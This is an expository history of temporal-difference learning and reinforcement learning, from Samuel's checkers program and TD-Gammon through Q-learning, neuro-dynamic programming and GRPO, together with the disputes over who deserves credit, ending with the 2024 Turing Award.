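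Practical programs more often use a *target network*, a copy of the approximator that supplies the targets and stays fixed for a number of steps, as *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) describes. This stops the target from moving at every update but does not remove the underlying problem. In Hanna's example, the target stays at 19.8 until w reaches it, then rises to 39.2.

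### Accurate values and good decisions

Even when TD learning converges, the resulting values may lead to bad decisions. Choosing between two states only requires knowing which is better. Suppose their true values are 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 still rank the states correctly, although each is off by 5. Estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3, but they would lead a program to choose the worse state.

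Weaver and Baxter raised this objection in a technical report of May 1999. Preprint listings date it December 2025, when it was uploaded. Their states A and B belong to a decision problem in which, from either state, one action leads to A with probability 0.8 and the other leads to B with probability 0.8. The best policy is to always choose the second action, which produces the process described earlier.

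The program ranks B above A only if w is negative. Weaver and Baxter started with w = −10, which gave estimates of −20 for A and −10 for B. These were far from the true values but implied the best policy. They then trained the program with TD on data from that policy. The weight rose to 0.88, which minimizes the error, and the estimates became 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B. If the program then headed for the state with the higher estimate, it would aim for A, and its average reward would fall from 0.64 to 0.04 per step.

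Weaver and Baxter's decision rule leaves out the immediate reward. Including it, as the Bellman equation does, would correct the choice in B but not in A, and the average reward would be 0.40. One might also object that the feature is larger in the worse state.

Weaver and Baxter's backgammon experiment answers that objection in part. The program computed a weighted sum of 209 ordinary inputs and passed it through a curved function. In about half the training runs, its results against a fixed opponent improved, dropped noticeably and then recovered. To study the drop, they took a network after 6,500 games and let a copy learn by watching the original play, which kept the policy fixed. They estimated the true values of 2,000 positions by playing each out 200 times. The copy's share of wins fell from 0.46 to 0.30. The error in its value estimates rose at first, then fell by half while its play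 was still getting worse.

The harm was temporary in the self-play runs, and smaller step sizes or a larger λ reduced it. Weaver and Baxter proposed learning the differences in value between alternative next states instead of the value of each state. Their proof that this never makes the policy worse covers only the two-state problem.

The difficulty can persist when a program keeps changing its policy to suit its latest values. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation* (2020) gives simple examples in which this process converges to the worst policy the approximator can represent. The program fits its values most closely in states it visits often, but its decisions also depend on the values of states it rarely or never visits.

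Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem covers only fixed policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon proved a weaker guarantee for two methods that change their policies. The methods' weights may oscillate forever, but they stay within a bounded region.

### Neural networks

Neural networks are less contrived than the spiral, and several researchers have proved convergence for them under restrictive conditions. In *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima* (2019), Cai and colleagues studied networks with one very wide hidden layer. With enough hidden units, each weight stays close to its random starting value, so the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of fixed features and the linear theory nearly applies. But such a network hardly learns new features, and learning them was the main contribution of the hidden units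 in Anderson's critic.

*Mean-field* theory describes a very wide network by the distribution of its hidden units' weights, and allows those weights to move far from their initial values. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (October 2026) applies the theory to ordinary TD updates.

Other recent work changes the algorithm or simplifies the data. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) sketches a convergence proof for TDC with a neural network whose final layer learns separately from the earlier ones. The program draws each state independently from the policy's long-run distribution. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* also proves convergence for independent samples. A program that follows a process sees states that depend on one another. It can draw them independently only if it already has a way to sample from the long-run distribution.

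According to the same paper, guarantees for methods that combine sampled transitions, delayed targets and nonlinear approximators "remain scarce". None of these results covers a network of ordinary width that learns from successive states selected by its own changing policy. The backgammon program TD-Gammon had learned this way by 1992.

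## How approximate dynamic programming took up the early work

By 1988 the temporal-difference error had appeared in a checkers program, a model of animal learning and a pole balancer, and Sutton had explained it as a way to predict. In 1989 Barto and colleagues, who now included Christopher Watkins, described the same error in terms of dynamic programming, which also includes a theory of how to choose actions.

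### The critic as policy evaluation

They asked what computational task the 1983 critic performed, and answered that it estimated the value function of the actor's current policy. In Bellman's method of improving a policy, a program works out the values for one policy and then uses them to find a better one. The critic approximates the first job and the actor approximates the second. The match is loose because dynamic programming finishes evaluating a policy before changing it, while the actor changes its policy at every step. The critic is therefore always estimating the values of an outdated policy.

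They also showed that r + γV(s′) is one of a family of targets, in which a program collects n rewards before adding its estimate for the state it has reached, discounted by γⁿ. Suppose the firm always tests its prototypes, with γ = 0.9, and currently estimates a prototype at 5, a device under test at 6 and an approved product at 10. The correct value of a prototype is 6.81. The one-step target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the two-step target is on average 0.81 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 5) = 6.08.

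Barto and colleagues, citing Watkins, wrote that the average target is always better than the current estimate. This is strictly true only of the largest error across all states, which shrinks to at most γⁿ times its size. A state whose estimate is already correct can still get a worse target if the estimates for later states are wrong.

### Q-learning

A value function alone does not tell the firm what to do. To compare selling with testing, it must know that testing leads to a device under test, and Werbos's HDP needed a model for this reason. Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, introduced a method that needs no model. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s: the expected discounted reward for taking that action once and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the program applies

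new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − old Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state.

Suppose the firm's estimates for a prototype are 5 for selling and 4 for testing, and its estimate for a device under test is 6. When it tests a prototype, with a step size of 0.1, the estimate for testing moves from 4 towards 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, to 4.14. If the device fails, the target for a device under test is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because selling has the higher estimate for a prototype. The target is the same even if the firm decides to test again. A program can therefore try poor actions while it learns the values of the best policy. With enough experience, the estimate for testing a prototype approaches 6.81, and the firm only has to compare that with the 5 for selling to choose between them.

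Watkins sketched a proof that Q-learning converges, and a full proof followed in 1992. The proof requires a table with a separate entry for every pair of state and action, and the program must keep trying every action in every state. The guarantee no longer holds with function approximation, because Q-learning bootstraps and is off-policy. Researchers have nevertheless combined Q-learning with neural networks. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), the first network that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels appeared in 2013.

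### TD-Gammon's network and its training

Backgammon was the main early test of a neural-network value function. Two players race their pieces along a track in opposite directions, and a player can send a lone opposing piece back to the start by landing on it. There are 21 different dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so a turn has about 420 possibilities, compared with about 30 in chess. This makes deep search impractical, so a program depends heavily on its evaluation function.

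In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, described networks that learned backgammon with TD(λ). For each of the 24 points on the board, four inputs encoded the number of White's pieces and four the number of Black's. Six more encoded the pieces waiting to re-enter, the pieces already off the board and whose turn it was. These 198 inputs were connected to a hidden layer of up to 40 units, and the output estimated White's probability of winning.

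The same network chose the moves for both sides, picking the move with the highest output for White and the lowest for Black. After each move, TD(λ) with λ = 0.7 and backpropagation adjusted the weights. At the end of the game, the result, 1 or 0, replaced the next prediction, so the network did not need the fixed term for extra pieces that Samuel's program had.

The first games were between two random players and lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, instead of the usual 50 to 60. Tesauro measured progress against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems:

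| Network | Training | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | about 1% |
| Board inputs only, taught by experts | Over 15,000 expert positions | 59.4% |
| Board inputs only, self-play | 200,000 games | 66.2% |
| Added hand-made features, self-play | Over 300,000 games | 73% |

The second and third rows compare Samuel's two approaches, learning from experts and learning from play. With the same inputs, self-play did better. The best self-taught network also won 55 per cent of 10,000 games against the best expert-taught one. Tesauro suggested that a network which imitates experts steers into complicated positions it cannot handle, while a self-taught one learns to handle the positions it creates.

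In these tests, Gammontool finished the game for both sides once their checkers had passed each other. This could have hidden a weakness in the network's play at that stage, but the help made little difference when Tesauro later tested the 40-unit network against another program. The network won 61.1 per cent of games with Gammontool's help and 60.2 per cent without it.

The hidden units had also formed their own features, which Samuel's program could not do. One unit responded to Black's lead in the race and another to Black's chances of a successful attack.

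### Hand-made features, search and human experts

The networks that played champions had more help. From version 1.0, TD-Gammon also received features that Tesauro had designed for an earlier program, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. The network in the last row of the table had 80 hidden units and more than 25,000 weights, and its training took over a month. Version 2.0 added a two-ply search. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gave these results against leading players:

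| Version | Games | Points lost overall | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

These samples are too small to establish how much the program improved. Even if every game had been worth only one point, chance would typically shift a 40-game average by 0.16 points, and doubled stakes make the real variation larger.

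Any improvement probably came partly from search. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver tested a similar program and found that searching two plies instead of one gained 0.25 points per game, as much as version 1.0 had lost to the experts. The deeper search changed the chosen move in 24 per cent of positions.

The better evidence of TD-Gammon's strength is that experts changed their play because of it. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece to a valuable point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis rated advancing one of the rear pieces higher. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost vanished from tournament play.

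TD-Gammon played this well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the difference between a good move and a bad one might be a hundredth of a point. Tesauro explained that the positions a player can reach in one turn are very similar, so the network's errors on them are about equal and it still ranks them correctly. In Weaver and Baxter's two-state example, by contrast, sharing a weight reversed the ranking.

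### How much the dice helped

Tesauro thought the dice made backgammon unusually suitable for learning by self-play. They force the player into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance it might explore only a narrow range and develop a bad strategy that works when it plays itself. Even random games end, because of the dice and the rule that pieces move only forwards, so there is always a result to learn from. The dice also make the true value function smooth, because a small change in the position usually changes the probability of winning only a little. Finally, some useful lessons, such as not leaving lone pieces exposed, need only a weighted sum of the inputs. The network learned these first and was soon better than a typical human beginner.

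Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that temporal-difference learning was not essential to the result. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made a copy with small random changes, and let the two play a few games. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the original network's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a program Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair credited self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and the frequent reversals of fortune in backgammon. While the two sides can still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stays between 15 and 85 per cent, so a player can learn something from almost any move.

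Pollack and Blair believed their network was about as good as Tesauro's early ones, which had never played Pubeval. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) used TD(λ) to train a network with the same number of hidden units as theirs, and it won 55.7 per cent of its games against Pubeval. When he repeated Pollack and Blair's experiment, the resulting network won 41 per cent, and its weights had stayed so small that it computed little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Self-play and dice are therefore enough to produce a fair player by almost any method, but TD learning captured interactions between features that Pollack and Blair's simpler method missed.

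Baxter and colleagues let their chess program, KnightCap, learn from games on an internet server by correcting its score for the position at the end of the best line it had searched. Its rating rose from about 1650 to 2110 in 308 games. A copy that started with the same piece values but learned from 600 games against itself lost to the server-trained version by 89 points to 11. Without dice to vary them, the self-play games had been too similar to one another.

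### What neuro-dynamic programming kept and added

In 1996 Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis brought these methods together in a book, *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. The title combines neural networks with dynamic programming, but Bertsekas, in the later overview, uses "neural network" for any adjustable formula, including polynomials and weighted sums of features. Much of the vocabulary translates directly:

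| Game programs | Reinforcement learning | Neuro-dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation function | Approximate value function, critic | Scoring function |
| Coefficients | Weights | Parameter vector |
| Dictionary of positions | Table of values | Lookup table representation |
| – | Q-value | Q-factor |

Approximate dynamic programming kept Bellman's equation and his two methods of successive approximation. In Bertsekas's account, its main addition was simulation. Bellman and Dreyfus had calculated values from known equations, but a simulator can supply sample costs even when nobody has written down the system's probabilities. It also visits the important states most often, so the approximation should fit best there. The other addition was analysis of how Bellman's methods behave when a fitted function replaces the exact values.

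Bertsekas uses chess programs as an example of approximate dynamic programming. These programs evaluate positions with scoring functions, whose weights programmers set by trial and error or, for Deep Thought, by training on grandmaster games. By this description, Shannon's 1950 formula and Samuel's polynomial are both approximate cost-to-go functions, Shannon's with parameters chosen by hand and Samuel's with learned parameters.

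In the 2002 overview, Bertsekas preferred to train on simulated data before the system starts operating, because a large system rarely produces enough data while it runs. Much reinforcement learning instead takes place during operation.

### Off-line training and on-line play

In *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2021), Bertsekas made this separation the basis of the whole subject. *Off-line training* produces an approximate value function, and sometimes a policy, before play starts. *On-line play* looks ahead from the current state, uses the trained function to score the states where the search stops, and takes the first action of the best plan. Engineers had used the same scheme in chemical plants since the 1970s under the name *model predictive control*, often with a simple formula in place of the trained function.

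Shannon's design consists almost entirely of on-line play. Its off-line part was choosing the coefficients, which Shannon did himself. Samuel's program has both parts, but they overlap because Alpha adjusted its weights during games. Once Alpha stopped learning, the search could use its formula as a product of off-line training.

*On-Line Policy Improvement Using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) added a further on-line step to TD-Gammon. The program played out many simulated games after each candidate move and chose the move with the best average result, a method called *rollout*. Rollout reduced the error rates of the players tested, which ranged from a random one to TD-Gammon, in some cases by a factor of five or more. A rollout can also stop after some moves and use the network's estimate for the rest. Bertsekas regards rollout as a single round of Bellman's policy improvement,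 and describes the searches that chess programs use to resolve captures as a limited form of it. Shannon's rule of following exchanges until the position is quiet is a search of this kind.

### The Newton-step interpretation

Bertsekas's central claim is that looking one step ahead amounts to a step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent. The overheated room from the discussion of Werbos's critics, with its hourly cost of x² + u², shows how. If the critic estimates the cost-to-go as Kx², the best u removes a fraction K/(1 + K) of the excess, and the Bellman equation becomes

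K = 1 + K/(1 + K)

The solution is K = 1.618. Suppose the estimate is K = 1. There the curve on the right-hand side has height 1.5 and slope ¼, so its tangent is 1.5 + ¼(K − 1), which equals K when K = 1.667. A controller that chooses its actions using K = 1 removes half the excess each hour, and the true cost of that policy is also 1.667x². Solving with the tangent in place of the curve therefore gives the cost of the policy that the estimate leads to.

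Near the solution, Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step. Here an estimate that is wrong by 0.618 produces a policy whose cost is only 0.049 above the best. Longer lookahead improves the starting point:

| Estimate K | Steps of lookahead | Excess removed each hour | True cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.667x² |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 1.619x² |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 1.980x² |
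| 0 | 1 | 0% | Infinite |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.667x² |

An estimate of 100 is far from the true value, but the resulting policy has a cost only 22 per cent above that of the best one. An estimate of 0 is much closer, yet with one step of lookahead it produces a disastrous policy, because the calculation shows no benefit from cooling the room. Adding a second step of lookahead fixes this. Bertsekas (2024) concludes in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that the on-line step largely determines the quality of the policy and that off-line training plays a secondary role.

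That conclusion is too strong for some of his own examples. It depends on starting close enough to the solution or looking far enough ahead, and the dice in backgammon make long lookahead impractical. TD-Gammon 1.0 searched only one ply, which earlier programs could also have done, and its advantage came from its trained network. Lookahead also requires a model or simulator, so the argument does not apply to an actor or Q-learner that has neither.

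### Adaptive critics in control engineering

Control engineers who followed Werbos developed the same parts under the name *adaptive critics*. They worked mostly on physical systems with continuous states, where a differentiable model can supply the critic with information on how costs change with each variable. In *Adaptive Critic Designs* (1997), Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch presented HDP, DHP and GDHP as a single family and proposed working versions of GDHP, which trains a critic on both values and slopes. Bertsekas recommended Werbos's 1992 overviews for the connections between this work and reinforcement learning. Both groups used the Bellman equation, but adaptive-critic researchers paid more attention to stability and to learning during operation, while researchers who followed TD-Gammon paid more attention to large state spaces that a computer can simulate.

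### AlphaZero and the critics in use today

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from self-play in 2017, has a network that gives a probability for each move, like the actor of 1983, and evaluates the position, like the critic. During training, a search starts from these probabilities and usually finds better moves, and the program adjusts the probabilities towards the search's choices. Samuel's program had similarly used the result of a search to correct its direct score for a position. AlphaZero chooses its training moves by probability, so its games vary even though chess and Go have no dice.

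The program trains its evaluations on the final results of its games, as TD(1) and the Widrow–Hoff rule would. It uses search to guide training, as Samuel did, but does not learn from the differences between successive predictions that give temporal-difference learning its name. It also searches during competition, and Bertsekas stresses that it then plays far better than the network does alone. He adds that Leela Chess and Stockfish have repeated the success of this design.

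Learned value functions also remain part of standard teaching. The 2025 edition of Bertsekas's textbook covers training cost functions as well as methods that adjust a policy directly. According to the page for his books, Bertsekas warns in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* that no method is guaranteed to work on most problems, but that there are enough methods that one has a reasonable chance of working.

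Some language-model training has dropped the critic. Proximal policy optimization, a common actor–critic method, trains a second large network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. The 2024 DeepSeekMath paper replaced this network with an average in a method called *group relative policy optimization*. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. DeepSeek used the method again for its reasoning model R1 in 2025.

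If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives signals of about +1.73 and −0.58. This is close to the reinforcement comparison in Sutton's thesis, except that the expected reward is measured anew for each question instead of learned. The method saves the memory and computation of a second network, and it suits tasks where a model can easily start again from the same question. But in its basic form, every word of an answer gets the same signal, including the correct steps of a solution that went wrong at the end. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the comparison provides no signal.

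## Who influenced whom, and who receives credit

Shannon, Samuel and Sutton described closely related ideas in 1950, 1959 and 1988. Samuel credited the basic design of his checkers program to Shannon and to Christopher Strachey, who had written an earlier one. Sutton, however, started from psychology and a theory about neurons, and noticed the resemblance to Samuel's program only later.

### How the Massachusetts group found its predecessors

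As a psychology student at Stanford, Sutton found Klopf's work in the library and wrote to him. Sutton recalls in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM) that Klopf suggested applying to the University of Massachusetts, where Barto was already working on a project to assess Klopf's theory. By 1978 Sutton was writing about learning rules driven by changes between successive predictions. The rules grew out of Klopf's ideas and from experiments on animal learning.

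Barto later wrote that the connection to Samuel "was not fully appreciated at first". He and Sutton recall knowing of it by 1981, which places the recognition between 1978 and 1981. Documents from the time provide firmer evidence, but from later years. Sutton's 1984 thesis tested a version of Samuel's rule, and in 1985 Selfridge and colleagues described the critic's way of passing evaluations back as "like Samuel's method", but refined and improved by Sutton.

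These recollections come from two people with a stake in being seen as original, but their 1981 model of conditioning fits what they say. They took its eligibility traces from Klopf and its tests from animal experiments, not from Samuel. They could have connected Samuel's work to animal learning sooner, because Minsky had discussed Samuel's program at length in a 1961 paper and suggested a link to secondary reinforcement in animals.

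Barto and Sutton found Witten's paper in 1981, while they were finishing their work on the actor and critic. Witten had first submitted it to a journal in 1974. His ideas came from a separate source, the work of the New Zealand researcher John Andreae. In the 1960s Andreae had developed STeLLA, a system that learned by trial and error and used a "leakback" process to pass credit to earlier steps. Andreae's work was little known and had little effect on later research, except through Witten.

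| Earlier work | When the Massachusetts group knew of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Klopf's theory (1972) | From the start, in 1977 | It was the subject of the project |
| Samuel's program (1959) | By 1981 | Their recollection; Sutton's 1984 thesis |
| Witten's controller (1977) | 1981 | Their recollection; Sutton's 1988 paper |
| Werbos's HDP (1977) | By 1987 | Werbos's recollection; their 1989 paper with Watkins |

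Samuel and Bellman apparently did not influence each other either. Barto reports finding no reference to either man's work in the other's publications. He thinks the most likely reason is that early AI researchers had too little contact with control engineers. He adds that checkers was far from the problems that interested Bellman. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bellman wrote about optimal play in checkers in 1965.

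### Two routes to dynamic programming

Werbos says the discussions that followed his 1987 paper led Barto and Sutton to make "major efforts" to pursue the connection with dynamic programming. He adds that Barto then encouraged Bertsekas's early work in the area.

Watkins made the same connection in a different way. In 1987 he was working on expert systems at Philips Research Labs in England and had not finished his PhD. Philips sent him to a workshop in California, where he asked during one talk whether the speaker had worked on animal learning. Sutton liked the question, introduced himself in the coffee break and gave him the 1983 paper on pole balancing.

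In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls that the algorithm seemed unrelated to any other theory, "like a new small island". He looked for an explanation in the company's small, slightly outdated library and found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Dreyfus. In spring 1989 he showed a draft of his work to Barto, who was on sabbatical at his college in Cambridge. He submitted his thesis that May.

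The two accounts are compatible. Sutton's 1988 paper mentioned dynamic programming, but Barto and colleagues wrote in 1989 that it did not develop the idea. They credited Werbos with first suggesting such algorithms in the context of dynamic programming, and Watkins with exploring the connection extensively. Barto and Sutton have since said that, for them, the full integration came only with Watkins.

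The 1989 paper also named Samuel as the earliest known user of a temporal-difference algorithm. It listed Witten's controller only as "related" work, along with the bucket brigade and some models of animal learning. That gives Witten too little credit, because his formula was the same as the paper's rule when each state has its own value. Sutton had credited him more fully in 1988.

Werbos also claims some influence on Sutton's later work. He says that in 1987 he stressed to Sutton the value of learning from simulated experience, and that this became the basis of Dyna, Sutton's design for systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. In a 1990 paper on Dyna, Sutton credited Werbos with arguing for AI systems that approximate dynamic programming. This confirms that Sutton drew on Werbos's 1987 paper, but not that the idea of simulated experience came from Werbos.

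### Werbos's claim to priority

Werbos writes in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* that the method he proposed in 1971–72 for training a critic is "essentially the same" as what others later called the temporal-difference method. In 1998 he had made a stronger claim, that temporal-difference learning is a special case of heuristic dynamic programming (HDP).

Werbos's description of TD as a special case of HDP is fair for TD(0). But the 1983 critic, which he also called a special case, and TD(λ) with λ above 0 both use eligibility traces, which HDP lacks. Werbos remarked that very few papers used a nonzero λ, but TD-Gammon, the best-known success of the 1990s, did.

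The dates also weaken his claim to the learning rule. He included the design in a thesis proposal in 1971–72 but did not publish it until 1977, the same year as Witten's paper. Samuel's program had been learning from successive scores since the 1950s.

Werbos has a stronger claim to the link between learning from reward and dynamic programming, which he published in 1968. He wrote in 1995 that this link became well known mainly through his later papers. So he may have been the first to see it but not have influenced anyone with it until 1987.

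In the same 1995 paper, he ranked critics by level. He put Widrow's 1973 critic at level zero, the 1983 critic and Q-learning at level one, and designs like his own DHP at level four. Some evidence supports the ranking. In a simulated aircraft landing with added noise and a shortened runway, a level-two critic crashed every time and a level-three critic crashed in 60 per cent of attempts. Critics at levels four and five later landed successfully in 80 per cent of attempts. These results don't show who learned from whom.

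### Competing histories

Sutton and Barto divide the history into three threads: trial-and-error learning, optimal control and temporal-difference learning. They say Watkins fully joined the last two in 1989. They discuss psychology and half-forgotten learning machines at length, and credit both Witten and Werbos. The temporal-difference thread, which they call the smallest, consists largely of their own work from 1978 onwards.

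Werbos begins with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea that reward and punishment determine behaviour and John von Neumann's idea of a numerical utility to maximize. He dates the field itself to 1988–1990, when several separate lines of work came together. He credits Widrow with the first working critic and Klopf with recruiting and funding Barto, but he mentions neither Witten nor Holland in his account of the field's origins.

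He also says that the 1983 critic came from intuitive arguments about how to improve Widrow's algorithm, while Barto traces it to secondary reinforcement in animals. The 1981 conditioning model is evidence for Barto's account, although Barto and Sutton took the word "critic" from Widrow.

Bertsekas treats neuro-dynamic programming and reinforcement learning as two names for dynamic programming with an approximate cost-to-go function. By this definition, the subject begins with Bellman, and neither Klopf nor the study of animal learning contributed to it. This definition describes the mathematics well, but it does not explain how Sutton arrived at his rule, since he was working from psychology.

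Control theorists give later dates. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), researchers formulated reinforcement learning towards the end of the 1980s and identified its strong ties to adaptive optimal control in the early 1990s. Its example is a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues, "Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control". Those dates fit the period when researchers in the two fields began to notice each other's work, but Witten had already put a temporal-difference rule inside an adaptive controller in 1977.

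### Air Force money and five years of freedom

Klopf persuaded his employer, the Air Force, to fund the project at the University of Massachusetts. The university hired Barto as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977, and Sutton joined about a year later. Three professors, Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli, were formally in charge. Arbib had founded a centre where computer scientists and engineers worked alongside neuroscientists. Few universities had such a centre at the time.

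The professors left the newcomers mostly alone for about five years. Barto had no teaching duties and felt no pressure to publish. In his 2025 article for Communications of the ACM, he writes that the only "deliverables" were annual reports and a final report, which were easy to produce because the group was learning so much.

Werbos recalls that some critics accused Klopf of spending Air Force research funds on promoting his own ideas. Barto and Sutton were paid to examine Klopf's theory and rejected parts of it, which is some evidence against the charge.

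The Air Force continued to support the group well beyond the first project. The 1985 paper on training acknowledges an Air Force contract, and the 1989 paper acknowledges two further grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) also supported the group after the early years. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* credits a series of NSF grants with making Barto's contributions possible and does not mention the Air Force. It lists the 1981 conditioning model among the pair's earliest breakthroughs, although by Barto's account the initial funding came from the Air Force.

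Other researchers paid little attention to the work at first. A graph in Barto's article shows that yearly citations to all his publications stayed low for a long time and then rose faster and faster. Some of that rise must reflect the growth of AI research as a whole, and the graph does not separate the 1983 paper from later work. But Werbos also remembered the 1983 paper becoming famous only in the 1990s. After five years, citations alone would have given a funder little reason to continue supporting the project.

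Barto uses this history to argue for public funding of basic research. A reinforcement-learning program has to balance exploitation (choosing the action that looks best so far) against exploration (trying others that may turn out better). He compares applied research to exploitation and basic research to exploration, and says funding agencies need a mix of both.

This history shows that open-ended funding can produce valuable results decades later, but not how often it does, because people seldom write histories of projects that failed. Judging such funding would require the average result across many projects, just as a program that explores estimates the value of each option from its average result. Barto's article describes a single, exceptionally good result. Andreae's work on STeLLA was also exploratory, and hardly anyone built on it.

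Not all the important steps depended on public grants. Samuel wrote his checkers program in his spare time at IBM, Tesauro developed TD-Gammon there, and Watkins worked out Q-learning while Philips employed him. But all three had some of the freedom of grant-funded researchers, since their employers had not ordered any of this work as a product.

Werbos's thesis committee did not let him pursue his whole design, which gives Barto's case some indirect support. But the part it let him keep was backpropagation, so the restriction also had benefits.

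### The 2024 Turing Award

In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery named Barto and Sutton winners of the 2024 Turing Award, which carries a $1 million prize. ACM (2025) credited them with "developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning".

In its full announcement, ACM calls temporal-difference learning Barto and Sutton's foremost contribution. Among their contributions, it also lists methods that adjust a policy directly, the use of neural networks to represent learned functions, and designs that combine learning with planning. It describes their 1998 textbook as perhaps equally influential, with more than 75,000 citations.

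The announcement mentions Turing and Samuel as forerunners, then says that little progress followed for decades. It omits Michie, Widrow, Klopf, Witten and Werbos, who all published relevant work between 1961 and 1977. It also gives the impression that, from the early 1980s, Barto and Sutton built on the theory of Markov decision processes. Watkins remembers the 1983 paper as having no such framework, which is why he looked for one.

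Watkins congratulated both winners of the ACM award and wrote that "they started the field". Werbos set out his competing claims between 1995 and 2006, before the award, so he was disputing the usual history and not ACM's decision.

Barto and Sutton could deserve an award for laying foundations even if others used the temporal-difference error first. ACM's further statement that they "introduced the main ideas" is harder to defend, given the earlier work published by Samuel, Witten and Werbos.
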